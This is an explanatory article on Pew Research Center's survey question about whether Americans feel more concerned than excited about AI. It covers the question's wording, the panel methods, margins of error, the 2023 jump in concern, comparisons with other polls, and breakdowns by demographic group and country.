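# Pew Research Center's question on whether Americans are more concerned than excited about AI

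## What the question asks and how the answers are collected

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling and research organization, has asked US adults six times since November 2021 how the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes them feel. They can answer that they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. In the latest survey, from June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 37% were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were more excited (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

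How much one can conclude from the percentages for this item (the concern question, for short) depends on its wording and on the panel of people who answer it.

### The wording and the three answers

Since December 2022, Pew has asked whether, overall, "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes the respondent feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. According to the questionnaire, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the survey software randomizes the order of the first two answers and always puts the third last. People who skim the list may favor the first answer they see. Randomizing the order balances this effect between excitement and concern across the sample, but not for the "equally" answer, which never appears first.

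The November 2021 version was longer. *AI and Human Enhancement* (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022) reports that respondents first read a one-sentence definition of "artificial intelligence computer programs" as software meant to learn tasks that people typically do, such as recognizing speech or pictures. Pew then asked about the increased use of those programs. The later wording refers to "artificial intelligence (AI)" instead.

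An answer in either version records which of the two feelings is stronger, but not how strong either one is. Suppose people scored their concern and their excitement from 0 to 10. Someone with 9 for both and someone with 1 for both would each answer "equally", though the first has strong mixed feelings and the second hardly cares. Someone with 2 for concern and 1 for excitement would count as "more concerned" despite being barely worried.

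The share of adults who answer "more concerned" can rise over time because people become less excited, even if they are no more worried. It can also stay the same while people become more worried. For example, someone whose concern stays at 5 while their excitement falls from 5 to 3 moves from "equally" to "more concerned." Someone whose concern rises from 4 to 9 while their excitement stays at 2 answers "more concerned" both times.

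The "equally" answer is the hardest of the three to interpret. Pew doesn't offer "neither" or "not sure", so indifferent and undecided people must pick one of the three or skip the question. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* topline shows that only 1% of respondents gave no answer in June 2026. In the same survey, 14% chose "not sure" when Pew offered it on a question about whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs. Some people with no settled view of AI presumably choose "equally" because it looks like the safest answer. The middle answer probably also attracts people who lean slightly one way and would say so if they had to choose, which would lower both of the other shares. Pew has offered the middle answer every time, so this affects the level of the "more concerned" share much more than its change over time.

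Two other questions from June 2025 give some idea of who is in the "equally" group. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, had people rate AI's risks and benefits for society separately. They found that 57% rated the risks as high, 25% rated the benefits as high, and 15% did both. In the same survey, 38% gave the "equally" answer to the concern question. Even if that 38% included everyone who rated both as high, at least 23% of adults, or six in ten of the "equally" group, did not rate both as high. Judging AI's effects on society is not the same as feeling concerned or excited, but the results suggest that only a minority of the "equally" group feel strongly both ways.

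### What people had in mind

In 2021 Pew asked everyone who said they were more concerned than excited, or more excited than concerned, to give the main reason in their own words. Among the "more concerned", Rainie and colleagues counted 19% who mentioned job losses, 16% who mentioned surveillance, hacking or privacy, and 12% who feared a loss of human connection. Another 8% thought AI would become too powerful, and the same share worried about people misusing it. The answers of the "more excited" were more concentrated, with 31% saying that AI makes life or society better, 13% that it saves time, and 10% that it is inevitable progress.

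These are percentages of each group, not of all adults. In 2021, 37% of adults were "more concerned", so about 7% of all adults gave job loss as their reason. About a fifth of each group wrote nothing. Pew did not ask the follow-up question of the 45% who had answered "equally", so it collected no reasons from the largest group that year.

People's reasons for concern may well have changed since 2021. In 2025, Pew again asked for reasons, this time from people who had rated the risks of AI for society as high. The most common reason, given by 27%, was that AI would erode human abilities and connections; 18% cited its effect on accurate information and 17% cited people's ability to control it. The lead-in to the question was different, so comparing the two lists can't show whether the reasons changed. Still, given the 2025 responses, it would be unwise to assume that the reasons people gave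 in 2021 explain their answers in 2026.

Answers also depend a lot on which use of AI a person has in mind. In the 2021 survey, 57% said they would be very or somewhat excited about AI that could do household chores, but only 9% said so about AI that could make important life decisions for people. More people were excited than concerned about AI that could do repetitive tasks at work (46% to 26%) and, by a smaller margin, AI that could diagnose medical problems (40% to 35%). More were concerned than excited about AI that could handle customer service calls (47% to 27%).

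For each of the six uses, between 16% and 27% said they were equally excited and concerned, compared with 45% for AI in general. One likely explanation is that people answering the general question weigh uses they welcome against uses they don't, so "equally" is a fair summary of their views. Another is that the questions on specific uses had five answers, including "somewhat excited" and "somewhat concerned", which people with a mild leaning could choose instead of "equally".

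### The panel behind the percentages

The respondents belong to the American Trends Panel, a group of US adults who have agreed to take Pew's surveys regularly. Each survey is called a wave and has its own dates and sample. The earliest members joined after random telephone calls. Since 2018, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), the Center has recruited members by mail. It draws household addresses at random from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and asks the adult with the next birthday to take part. This gives nearly every adult a chance of selection, unlike a website poll of volunteers.

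| Field dates | Respondents | Wording | How people answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 1–7, 2021 | 10,260 | "Computer programs", with definition | Online |
| Dec. 12–18, 2022 | 11,004 | Current | Online |
| July 31–Aug. 6, 2023 | 11,201 | Current | Online |
| Aug. 12–18, 2024 | 5,410 | Current | Mostly online, some by telephone |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 5,023 | Current | 4,842 online, 181 by telephone |
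| June 22–28, 2026 | 3,488 | Current | 3,362 online, 126 by telephone |

Few of the people Pew tries to recruit end up answering the concern question. For the 2026 wave, 12% responded to the recruitment survey, 74% of those invited to join the panel agreed, 40% of those who agreed were still active, and 86% of the members sampled for the wave completed it. Multiplying these four rates gives a cumulative response rate of about 3%. The cumulative rate was also 3% in 2021 and 2025, and 4% in 2022.

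Pew tries to correct for this by weighting answers from underrepresented groups more and those from overrepresented groups less, until the sample matches the population on age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, party affiliation, religion, frequency of internet use and several other traits. Weighting can directly correct only for these traits. People who join a mostly online panel may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age, education and internet habits. If so, the true "more concerned" share would be somewhat higher than the published one. If this bias is steady over time, it distorts the share in each survey more than the change between surveys.

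### Margins of error and comparisons between waves

The margin of error is the range around a percentage that allows for chance in who is sampled. Pew gives it at the 95% confidence level, which means that if the Center drew many samples in the same way, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the figure for the whole population. In June 2026 the margin was 1.8 percentage points, so the range around the 52% figure is 50.2% to 53.8%. The margin does not cover errors caused by the wording of the question or by the absence of people who never joined the panel.

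The sample shrank by two thirds between 2021 and 2026, but the margin of error grew only from 1.6 to 1.8 points. This is mainly because the 2021 sample needed more unequal weights, which reduce precision. An unweighted simple random sample would need about 3,750 people for a margin of 1.6 points and about 2,960 for 1.8 points. In 2021 Pew invited the entire active panel and used weights to correct its makeup. In 2026 it chose a smaller set of members whose makeup was already close to the population's, except that it deliberately included extra Asian adults.

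When two waves differ, both percentages carry error, and the margin for the difference is larger than either margin alone:

margin of the difference = √(first margin² + second margin²)

The margin of error for the difference between 2025 and 2026 is √(1.6² + 1.8²), or 2.4 points. The "more concerned" share rose from 50% to 52% between those waves, which chance alone could produce. The published figures are rounded, so the gap before rounding could be anything from 1 to 3 points. Between 2021 and 2026 the share rose 15 points, again with a margin of 2.4 points, and that is far too much for chance.

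The true margin is probably a little smaller than the rule gives, because the rule treats the two samples as unrelated. Both come from one panel, and some people answer in both waves, usually in much the same way. The margin is considerably wider for some groups. Adults under 30 had a margin of 5.0 points in 2021 and 4.2 in 2025, so a change between those two waves has to exceed about 6.5 points to be distinguishable from chance.

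### What changed from one wave to the next

Pew has changed several features of the survey since 2021, and the effect of any of these changes could be mistaken for a change in opinion. They probably don't explain the one large jump in the series, when the "more concerned" share rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The question text was identical in *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) and in Pew Research Center's August 2023 *Survey question wording and topline*. Both waves ran entirely online, and both asked the question immediately after the same one about how much a person has heard or read about AI.

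Pew changed the wording earlier, between 2021 and 2022. It moved the definition of AI out of this question and into the awareness question, which people still read just before answering this one. The definition mentions "computer programs" that recognize speech or pictures, which makes AI sound tame, so the older version might have held concern down. After the change, the "more concerned" share rose by one point, within the 2.1-point margin of error for the difference. Unless a real shift in opinion offset its effect, the new wording made little difference.

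An earlier question can affect how people answer the next one. In 2021, just before the AI question, a random half of the sample said whether technology has had a mostly positive or mostly negative effect on society, and the other half answered the same question about science. Positive answers outnumbered negative ones, 48% to 11% for technology and 65% to 7% for science. People who had just given a positive answer may have been more willing to express excitement about AI, which would have lowered the 2021 "more concerned" share. Because the split was random, comparing the two halves would show whether it mattered which question people had answered first, but not how they would have responded without either one.

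The awareness question could affect answers by calling alarming news to mind, or by reminding people how little they know and making them more likely to choose "equally". It was probably still in place in 2025, since that year's topline (Pew Research Center, 2025) again opens with it and the definition of AI.

By 2026 it had apparently been dropped. The concern question comes first in the published questionnaire, with no sign that an earlier question was withheld, whereas Pew does flag withheld questions at the start of another extract from the same survey, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). If so, respondents in 2026 answered with their own idea of AI in mind, perhaps chatbots more than speech recognition. Many people may find that idea more worrying, which could account for some of the two-point rise since 2025, though the rise is too small to need an explanation.

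Pew added telephone interviews to the series in August 2024, according to the notes to Pew Research Center's *Topline* (2025). Until June of that year, it had lent tablets to panel members without internet at home. On the telephone, an interviewer reads the three answers aloud, and listeners may favor the last one they hear, which is always "equally". People may also give more upbeat answers to an interviewer than they would on a screen. Both tendencies would lower the "more concerned" share. A telephone option can also bring in people who would not have accepted a tablet, and if they are warier of AI than other members, the share would rise.

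Telephone interviewing can have little effect on the national figure, because only 3.6% of respondents answered by telephone in both 2025 and 2026. If it changed the answers of 20% of them, all in the same direction, the national figure would move by about 0.7 percentage points, or by 1.4 if weighting doubled their influence.

Pew also changed how it weights the sample. In 2021 and 2022 it matched the sample to the population on party affiliation and voter registration, but not on how people had voted. In 2025 and 2026 it added turnout and candidate choice in the 2024 presidential election. Matching on turnout could shift the result in either direction if voters and nonvoters feel differently about AI. Matching on candidate choice could hardly shift it, because by 2025 Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to be "more concerned" (50% and 51%). Moving five points of the sample's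 weight from one party to the other would have changed the national share by about 0.05 points, compared with 0.7 points in 2021, when the parties were 14 points apart.

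## How the answers changed from 2021 to 2026

Almost all of the rise in the "more concerned" share happened between December 2022 and August 2023. The share had barely moved in the year before, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The full series below comes from Pew Research Center's June 2026 topline, and the margins of error are those Pew published for each wave.

| Field dates | Respondents | Margin of error (points) | More concerned | Equally | More excited |
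|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 1–7, 2021 | 10,260 | ±1.6 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| Dec. 12–18, 2022 | 11,004 | ±1.4 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July 31–Aug. 6, 2023 | 11,201 | ±1.4 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| Aug. 12–18, 2024 | 5,410 | ±1.6 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 5,023 | ±1.6 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 22–28, 2026 | 3,488 | ±1.8 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The three shares do not always add up to 100%, because of rounding and because up to 2% of respondents gave no answer.

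### A slow start, a jump and a plateau

Between November 2021 and December 2022, the "more concerned" share rose by one point, which is within the 2.1-point margin of error for the difference. The "more excited" share fell from 18% to 15%. Pew's published margins apply to shares near 50%, and smaller shares have narrower margins. For shares of 15% to 18%, the margin for the difference is about 1.6 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. Excitement may therefore have started to fade before concern rose. But Pew also changed the question's wording between these two waves, which could explain the fall instead.

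Over the next eight months, the "more concerned" share rose by 14 points, seven times the 2.0-point margin of error. The "equally" share fell by 10 points and the "more excited" share by 5, while the share giving no answer rose by 1.

The totals don't show how many of the newly concerned came from the "equally" group and how many from the excited group. In a group of 100 people who match the national percentages, ten who answered "equally" and four of the excited could have become "more concerned", while another excited person skipped the question. Or five excited people could have moved to "equally", while 14 others moved from "equally" to "more concerned" and one more from the "equally" group skipped the question. Both versions produce the August 2023 figures exactly, but in the second nobody went from mostly excited to mostly concerned. Some people may also have left the "more concerned"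 group, in which case more than 14 in 100 must have joined it.

Pew surveys the same panel each time, so it could match each person's answers to see who switched. Its account of the August 2023 wave lists only 571 active panel members who had joined since December 2022. At least 10,630 of the 11,201 respondents were therefore already on the panel in December, and many of them presumably answered both times.

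Since August 2023, the share of Americans more concerned than excited has been 52%, 51%, 50% and 52%. The largest fall, from 2023 to 2025, was 2 points, within the 2.1-point margin of error, and the rise the following year was also within its margin. The published share was the same in 2026 as in 2023. The margin for that comparison is 2.3 points, so a real change of two points, or three allowing for rounding, could have gone undetected, but a change close to the size of the 2023 jump would have been detected.

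The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited has risen 15 points since 2021, but 14 of those points came in under eight months, and the latest reading is no higher than the one in August 2023. McClain and Park describe the latest reading as "up from 37% in 2021", which is correct but could suggest a steady climb of about three points a year. They do add that, among people aged 30 and older, concern rose mainly in the first two years.

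Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, points out that the "more concerned" outnumbered the "more excited" by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. But the ratio had already passed five to one by August 2023.

### Whether the survey itself produced the jump

The usual methodological explanations don't account for the change in answers between December 2022 and August 2023. Pew kept the wording, the preceding question and the online format the same, and it weighted both samples on the same political traits.

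Changes in the panel's membership can't explain much of the rise from 38% to 52% either. If all 571 new members had taken part in August 2023 and answered "more concerned", and the share among longer-standing members had stayed at 38%, the total before weighting would have been only 41%. The new members' effect was probably smaller than that after weighting, because Pew had recruited extra Asian adults that spring and would have given their answers less weight.

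The effect of people leaving the panel or skipping the August survey is harder to check. Their absence alone could have raised the share from 38% to 52% only if they had made up 27% of the December sample and none of them had answered "more concerned", which is very unlikely.

According to Pew Research Center's 2023 topline, respondents to the December survey answered other questions before the ones about AI, and those questions might have relaxed them. But an order effect of 14 points would be very large, and the other waves make it even less plausible. The December reading is within a point of the 2021 reading, and the August reading is within two points of the three that followed, although Pew changed the sample size, added telephone interviews and asked different questions around this one. The jump could be an artefact only if something had lowered both of the first two readings or raised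 all of the last four.

### What other pollsters have found

An independent series running from 2022 to 2023 would be the best check on the jump, but the two repeated surveys closest to Pew's in method start too late. Gallup's begins in 2023 and Quinnipiac University's in 2025. Both can still help check the plateau, and neither shows one.

| Answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
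| Pew: more concerned than excited | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 31% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | – | – | 44% | 55% |

Gallup runs its survey with Bentley University, using a panel it recruits at random. People can answer that AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup surveyed 5,835 adults in spring 2024 and found that the "more harm" share had dropped nine points in a year, while 56% chose "equal amounts". Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the "more harm" share stayed low for another year, then rose back to 39%. With samples of several thousand, chance can't plausibly explain swings of eight or nine points.

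Gallup and Pew both found that opinion in 2026 was about as negative as in 2023, but their results differ for the years between. This may be because they asked different questions. In 2025, 50% of adults told Pew they were more concerned than excited, while 31% told Gallup that AI does more harm than good. Leaving sampling error aside, at least 19% of adults must have been more concerned than excited without believing that AI does more harm than good. If 8% of adults, all from this group, came to believe it did over the following year, Gallup's figure would rise from 31% to 39% and Pew's would not change. Gallup's dip in 2024 could have happened the same way in reverse, if people decided that AI's harms and benefits were about equal but remained more concerned than excited.

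The Quinnipiac question is about a person's own day-to-day life and has no middle answer. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% more good than harm. The "more harm" share had been 44% a year earlier, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. The 2026 sample was small, at 1,397 adults, but even if each poll had a margin of error of 4 points, the 11-point rise would exceed the 5.7-point margin for the difference. Someone whose view shifted from slightly positive to slightly negative would change answers in Quinnipiac's poll but could answer "equally" both times in Pew's.

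Two readings are weak evidence of a trend, and what people expect for their own lives may differ from how they feel about AI in general. Still, Gallup and Quinnipiac both found that opinion worsened sharply between 2025 and 2026, while Pew found a two-point rise in concern that could be chance. Some negative opinion probably grew stronger that year in ways Pew's question can't measure.

The surveys' results are much more consistent on the overall balance of opinion. Roser compared Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac with surveys by Ipsos and the Annenberg Public Policy Center, all based on random samples, and found more negative than positive views in every one. In the Ipsos survey of October 2026, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good". Roser left out polls of people who volunteer for a panel, because their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans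 under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to its own panel.

### Possible causes of the jump

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Virtualization Review's *AI in the Workplace* (2023) pointed out that Pew's December wave followed less than two weeks later. Although the wave came after the release, few people can have had time to form a view of ChatGPT. In March 2023, OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, and an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May, the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement that named extinction as a risk from AI. Pew asked its question again two months later.

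Direct experience with ChatGPT is unlikely to be the main cause of the 14-point rise in the "more concerned" share. A separate Pew survey in July 2023 found that 18% of adults had used ChatGPT and 27% had heard nothing about it. More than three quarters of those users would have had to become "more concerned" to produce the rise on their own. Use kept growing, to 34% in early 2025 and 44% in February 2026, when the question about use was slightly different, but the "more concerned" share stayed where it was.

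News coverage is a better candidate, since it reached far more people than the chatbot did. The share who had heard a lot about AI rose by seven points between the two waves. In TechNewsWorld's *Pew Finds More Americans Worried About AI Than Excited by It*, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, blamed negative headlines and a policy debate focused on risks. The technology analyst Rob Enderle argued that articles about risks attract more readers than articles about benefits. Both explanations fit the timing, but neither man compared coverage with opinion. Warnings about AI also continued after August 2023, so if they caused the jump, it is unclear why they had so little effect on the national share afterward. Perhaps the people most open to them had already changed their answer.

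Greg Sterling, another analyst, told TechNewsWorld that films and novels had long portrayed AI as malevolent. That could help explain why concern is high, but not why it rose suddenly, unless the new chatbots made the old stories seem more believable.

Castro also suggested that people had very different technologies in mind when they thought of "AI" in 2021. If so, the jump is partly a reaction to new technology, since a person could feel as relaxed about speech recognition as before and still be alarmed by a machine that writes essays. Pew gave people the same definition of AI in both waves, which should have limited such a shift. By February 2026, 29% named chatbots as the first type of AI that came to mind, compared with 8% for robots and science fiction. Pew has no matching figure for 2022, so there is no way to measure how much the meaning had changed by the following summer.

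Even after the jump in concern, people's views of AI varied by use. In the August 2023 wave, Pew's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* found that 49% thought AI did more to help than hurt people looking for products and services online, while 15% thought the opposite. On keeping personal information private, 53% said AI hurt more and 10% said it helped more.

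The survey dates are too far apart to isolate a cause, because ChatGPT's spread, GPT-4, the open letter and the coverage of all three fall between the same two waves. The figures would have been the same whether concern rose gradually from January, jumped in May, or reached 56% in June and then partly fell back. Monthly surveys could have distinguished between some of these possibilities.

### What moved while the national share stayed flat

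Americans' expectations about AI's effect on jobs have clearly worsened since 2024. The share of adults who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Pew used the same wording both times, and the seven-point rise is about three times the margin of error of 2.4 points. The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%, while the share who thought AI would not make much difference fell from 14% to 10% and the share who were not sure fell from 16% to 14%. Gallup, which asks about the next 10 years, found a similar increase in the share expecting fewer jobs, from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026.

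The "more concerned" share was 51% and 52%, respectively, in the same two Pew waves. People who were already "more concerned" could start to expect job losses without changing their answer to the concern question. Others may expect losses without being especially worried by them. In June 2026, 71% of adults expected fewer jobs and 52% were "more concerned", so at least 19% expected fewer jobs without being "more concerned".

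Views of AI's wider effects also seem to have become more negative. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults. Of those surveyed, 40% expected AI's impact on society over the next 20 years to be negative, 16% positive, and 31% equally positive and negative. People were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31% expecting a negative effect and 23% a positive one.

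In August 2024, when Pew asked about the impact "on the U.S.", 34% expected it to be negative and 16% positive. The new wording refers to "society", which might account for part of the six-point increase in negative answers. Most of that increase was in the strongest answer, "very negative", which rose from 15% to 20%, a change that the concern question would not show.

Gottfried and colleagues also found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Eight months later, the "too fast" share was 64% in an AP-NORC Center poll, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

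Not every measure has become more negative. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the share of adults who said they would never trust AI to make important decisions for them fell from 63% to 54% (Pew Research Center, 2025). The share who were not sure rose from 23% to 33%, while the share who thought they would come to trust it stayed at 13%.

Since 2023, the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has changed more within some groups than overall. It has risen among adults under 30, fallen among those aged 50 to 64, and moved in opposite directions among Republicans and Democrats.

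## Which groups are more concerned, and how the gaps have moved

In 2021, older Americans were more likely than younger ones to be more concerned than excited about AI, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats. The party gap had closed by June 2025, and a year later adults under 30 had almost caught up with those 65 and older.

### Age

McClain and Park give the "more concerned" share for four age groups in every wave:

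| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group between December 2022 and August 2023. Over the next three years, it rose another 13 points among adults under 30 but fell 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The other two age groups changed by 3 points or less, which could be chance.

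The national share is an average of the four group shares, weighted by the size of each group. Adults under 30 make up roughly 20% of the adult population, those aged 30 to 49 about 34%, and the two older groups about 23% each. The change from 2023 to 2026 is therefore:

0.20 × 13 + 0.34 × 3 − 0.23 × 12 − 0.23 × 2 ≈ 0.4 points

The youngest group added 2.6 points to the total and the 50-to-64 group subtracted 2.8. These changes reflect shifts in opinion within each group. Changes in the groups' relative sizes can hardly have mattered, since the country's age makeup changes little in three years.

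Young adults also lost much of their enthusiasm. In 2021, 25% of those under 30 were more excited than concerned, the highest share of any age group. By 2026 that share had fallen to 11%, and the concerned outnumbered the excited five to one. Among people aged 50 to 64, the excited share barely changed, from 7% in 2023 to 8% in 2026, so most of the 12-point fall in their concern must have been matched by a rise in "equally" answers.

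Some of the yearly changes among under-30s could be due to chance. The margin of error for this group was 5.0 points in 2021, 4.3 in 2022 and 4.2 in 2025. Pew Research Center lists no margins by age for 2026, but the margin was probably about 5 points because the sample was smaller. If the 2023 and 2024 margins were close to those of the neighboring waves, a change between consecutive waves must exceed 6 to 6.6 points to be distinguishable from chance. The 13-point rise in 2023 and the 8-point rises in 2025 and 2026 exceed that threshold, but the small dips in 2022 and 2024 do not. The 2026 survey was the first in which a majority of under-30s were "more concerned", though the true share could be as low as 50%.

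Among people aged 50 to 64, the fall over three years is more than twice its margin of error, though no single year's fall clearly exceeds its own margin.

The people in each age group change over time. Someone who was 26 in November 2021 was 30 or 31 in June 2026 and counted in the next group up. By then, people who were 13 to 17 in 2021 had joined the youngest group and made up nearly two fifths of it.

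However, this turnover can't explain the recent rise among the under-30s. About 24% of them had turned 18 since August 2023. If the other 76% had stayed at the 2023 share of 42%, 96% of the newcomers would have had to be "more concerned" for the group to reach 55%. Turnover does explain a little of the fall among people aged 50 to 64. About a fifth of that group had entered it since August 2023, replacing people who turned 65. If 48% of those entering and 60% of those leaving were "more concerned", the exchange accounts for about 2 points of the group's 12-point fall.

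Expectations about jobs may partly explain why young adults became more concerned. Between August 2024 and June 2026, the share who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs rose most among under-30s (from 61% to 73%), followed by people aged 30 to 49 (66% to 74%), 65 and older (58% to 63%), and 50 to 64 (69% to 72%). Ranking the groups by how much their concern changed over the same period gives the same order, though with only four groups that could be a coincidence. Job expectations also don't explain why concern fell 9 points among people aged 50 to 64, who had not become more hopeful about jobs.

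Young adults were already more pessimistic than older adults about some of AI's effects. In June 2025, Kennedy and colleagues found that 61% of under-30s thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of those 65 and older. For forming meaningful relationships, the shares were 58% and 40%. Yet under-30s were less likely than the oldest group to be "more concerned" at the time (47% compared with 56%). Feeling powerless may have added to older people's concern. Among those 65 and older, 74% thought they had little or no control over AI's use in their lives, compared with 42% of under-30s.

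### Party

Counting independents with the party they lean toward, Pew found that 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were "more concerned" in 2021. Both shares rose by about 15 points, to 59% and 46% in August 2023. By June 2025 they were 50% and 51%, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). The nine-point fall among Republicans and the five-point rise among Democrats since 2023 are both too large to be chance, but the remaining one-point gap between the parties could easily be chance.

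If each party and its leaners make up about 45% of adults, the shift among Republicans lowered the national share who are more concerned than excited by about 4 points, and the shift among Democrats raised it by about 2. The net drop of about 2 points matches the fall from 52% to 50% between 2023 and 2025.

Anderson and Bishop do not explain why the gap closed. One possible reason is the change of president in January 2025, when Donald Trump, a Republican, succeeded Joe Biden, a Democrat. People tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it. Good Morning America reported that the share of Republicans who lacked confidence in the government's regulation of AI fell from 70% in 2024 to 61% in 2026, and suggested that the new president might be why the parties' views had diverged. In *How People Around the World View AI*, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) found that in most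 of 25 countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI effectively.

In March 2025, 44% of Americans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 47% had little or no trust in it to do so. Trust was higher among Republicans (54%) than Democrats (36%). More Democrats trusted the European Union (54%) than trusted their own country, while 33% of Republicans trusted the EU. Large majorities in both parties distrusted China (81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats).

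Trust in regulation is a poor predictor of concern about AI. In March 2025, Republicans were 18 points more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI, yet three months later the two parties were equally concerned. Democratic concern rose 20 points between 2021 and 2025, but 15 of those points came by August 2023, while Biden was in office. The change of president could explain the fall in Republican concern and perhaps the last five points of the Democratic rise.

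People switching parties could also have narrowed the gap without anyone changing their mind about AI, but only to a limited extent. Even if a tenth of Republicans in 2025 had joined since 2023 and none of them were "more concerned", the "more concerned" share of Republicans would have fallen only from 59% to 53%.

Republicans and Democrats can be equally likely to say they are more concerned than excited and still differ in how strongly they feel. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. YouGov surveys people who volunteer for its panel, and it treats independents as a separate group, so its figures are not directly comparable with Pew's. The poll also came 15 months after Pew's June 2025 wave, and the parties may have moved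 apart in the meantime. Still, a 24-point gap makes it unlikely that Republicans and Democrats now see AI in the same way.

### Gender, education and race

Rainie and colleagues and Kennedy and colleagues published breakdowns for 2021 and 2025 that allow a comparison of the "more concerned" share by gender, education and race:

| Group | 2021 | 2025 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 34% | 45% | +11 |
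| Women | 40% | 55% | +15 |
| High school or less | 41% | 54% | +13 |
| Some college | 38% | 53% | +15 |
| College graduates | 34% | 46% | +12 |
| Postgraduates | 29% | 43% | +14 |
| White | 38% | 52% | +14 |
| Black | 44% | 51% | +7 |
| Hispanic | 32% | 47% | +15 |
| Asian (English speakers) | 21% | – | – |

Women were more concerned than men in both years, by 6 points and then by 10. Each gap is larger than its margin of error of about 3.2 points. The 4-point increase in the gap could be due to chance, because the margin of error for a difference between two gaps is about 4.5 points. Men were more likely than women to be excited, although the share of men who were excited fell from 22% to 13%.

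The education gap has hardly changed. Adults with no more than a high school diploma were 12 points more likely than postgraduates to be "more concerned" in 2021 and 11 points more likely in 2025. In 2025, the main divide was between people with and without a college degree. The three-point difference between college graduates and postgraduates was within its margin of error of 4.8 points, and the one-point difference between the two groups without degrees was also within its margin.

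Racial differences are harder to measure because the samples are much smaller. In 2021 the margin of error was 1.8 points for White adults, 5.1 for Black adults, 5.0 for Hispanic adults and 8.0 for Asian adults. Black adults were clearly more concerned than Hispanic adults, by 12 points. The 6-point gaps between White adults and each of these two groups were only just larger than their margins, and rounding alone could explain the excess. By 2025 the shares for White, Black and Hispanic adults were within 5 points of each other. The rise among Black adults looks smaller than the others, but the margin for that change was probably about 7 points, so it is uncertain whether their concern rose at all.

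The 2021 figure for Asian adults comes from only 356 people, all interviewed in English, so it may not represent Asian Americans who are less comfortable in English. The gap with White adults was 17 points, about twice its margin of error, so English-speaking Asian adults were almost certainly less concerned than White adults. The 2025 figure is unusable because the three shares Pew published for Asian adults add up to 112%.

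NextShark's *Asian Americans more optimistic than pessimistic about AI, survey finds* reports a similar pattern in a later Pew survey, from February 2026. Asian adults were the only major racial group with more positive than negative views of AI. They were also the most likely to use chatbots, at 70%, compared with 49% of Black and Hispanic adults and 46% of White adults.

Each of these comparisons covers one trait, but the traits overlap. For example, Hispanic and Asian adults are younger on average than White adults, and young people were less concerned in 2021. But age can explain only a small part of the 17-point gap between White and Asian adults, since the youngest and oldest Americans were 12 points apart that year.

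### Other countries

In spring 2025 Pew put the concern question to 28,333 adults in 24 other countries, and Poushter and colleagues compared their answers with those Americans gave in June. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. The United States and Italy had the highest "more concerned" shares. These are the five highest and five lowest countries:

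| Country | More concerned | Equally | More excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 1% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Australia | 49% | 38% | 13% | 0% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% |
| Greece | 47% | 39% | 10% | 3% |
| Turkey | 26% | 35% | 19% | 20% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 16% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% |
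| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% |

Countries with low concern rarely had high excitement. "Equally concerned and excited" was the most common answer in 15 of the 25 countries, and "more excited" was the most common in none. Israel had the largest share of people who were more excited, at less than three in ten.

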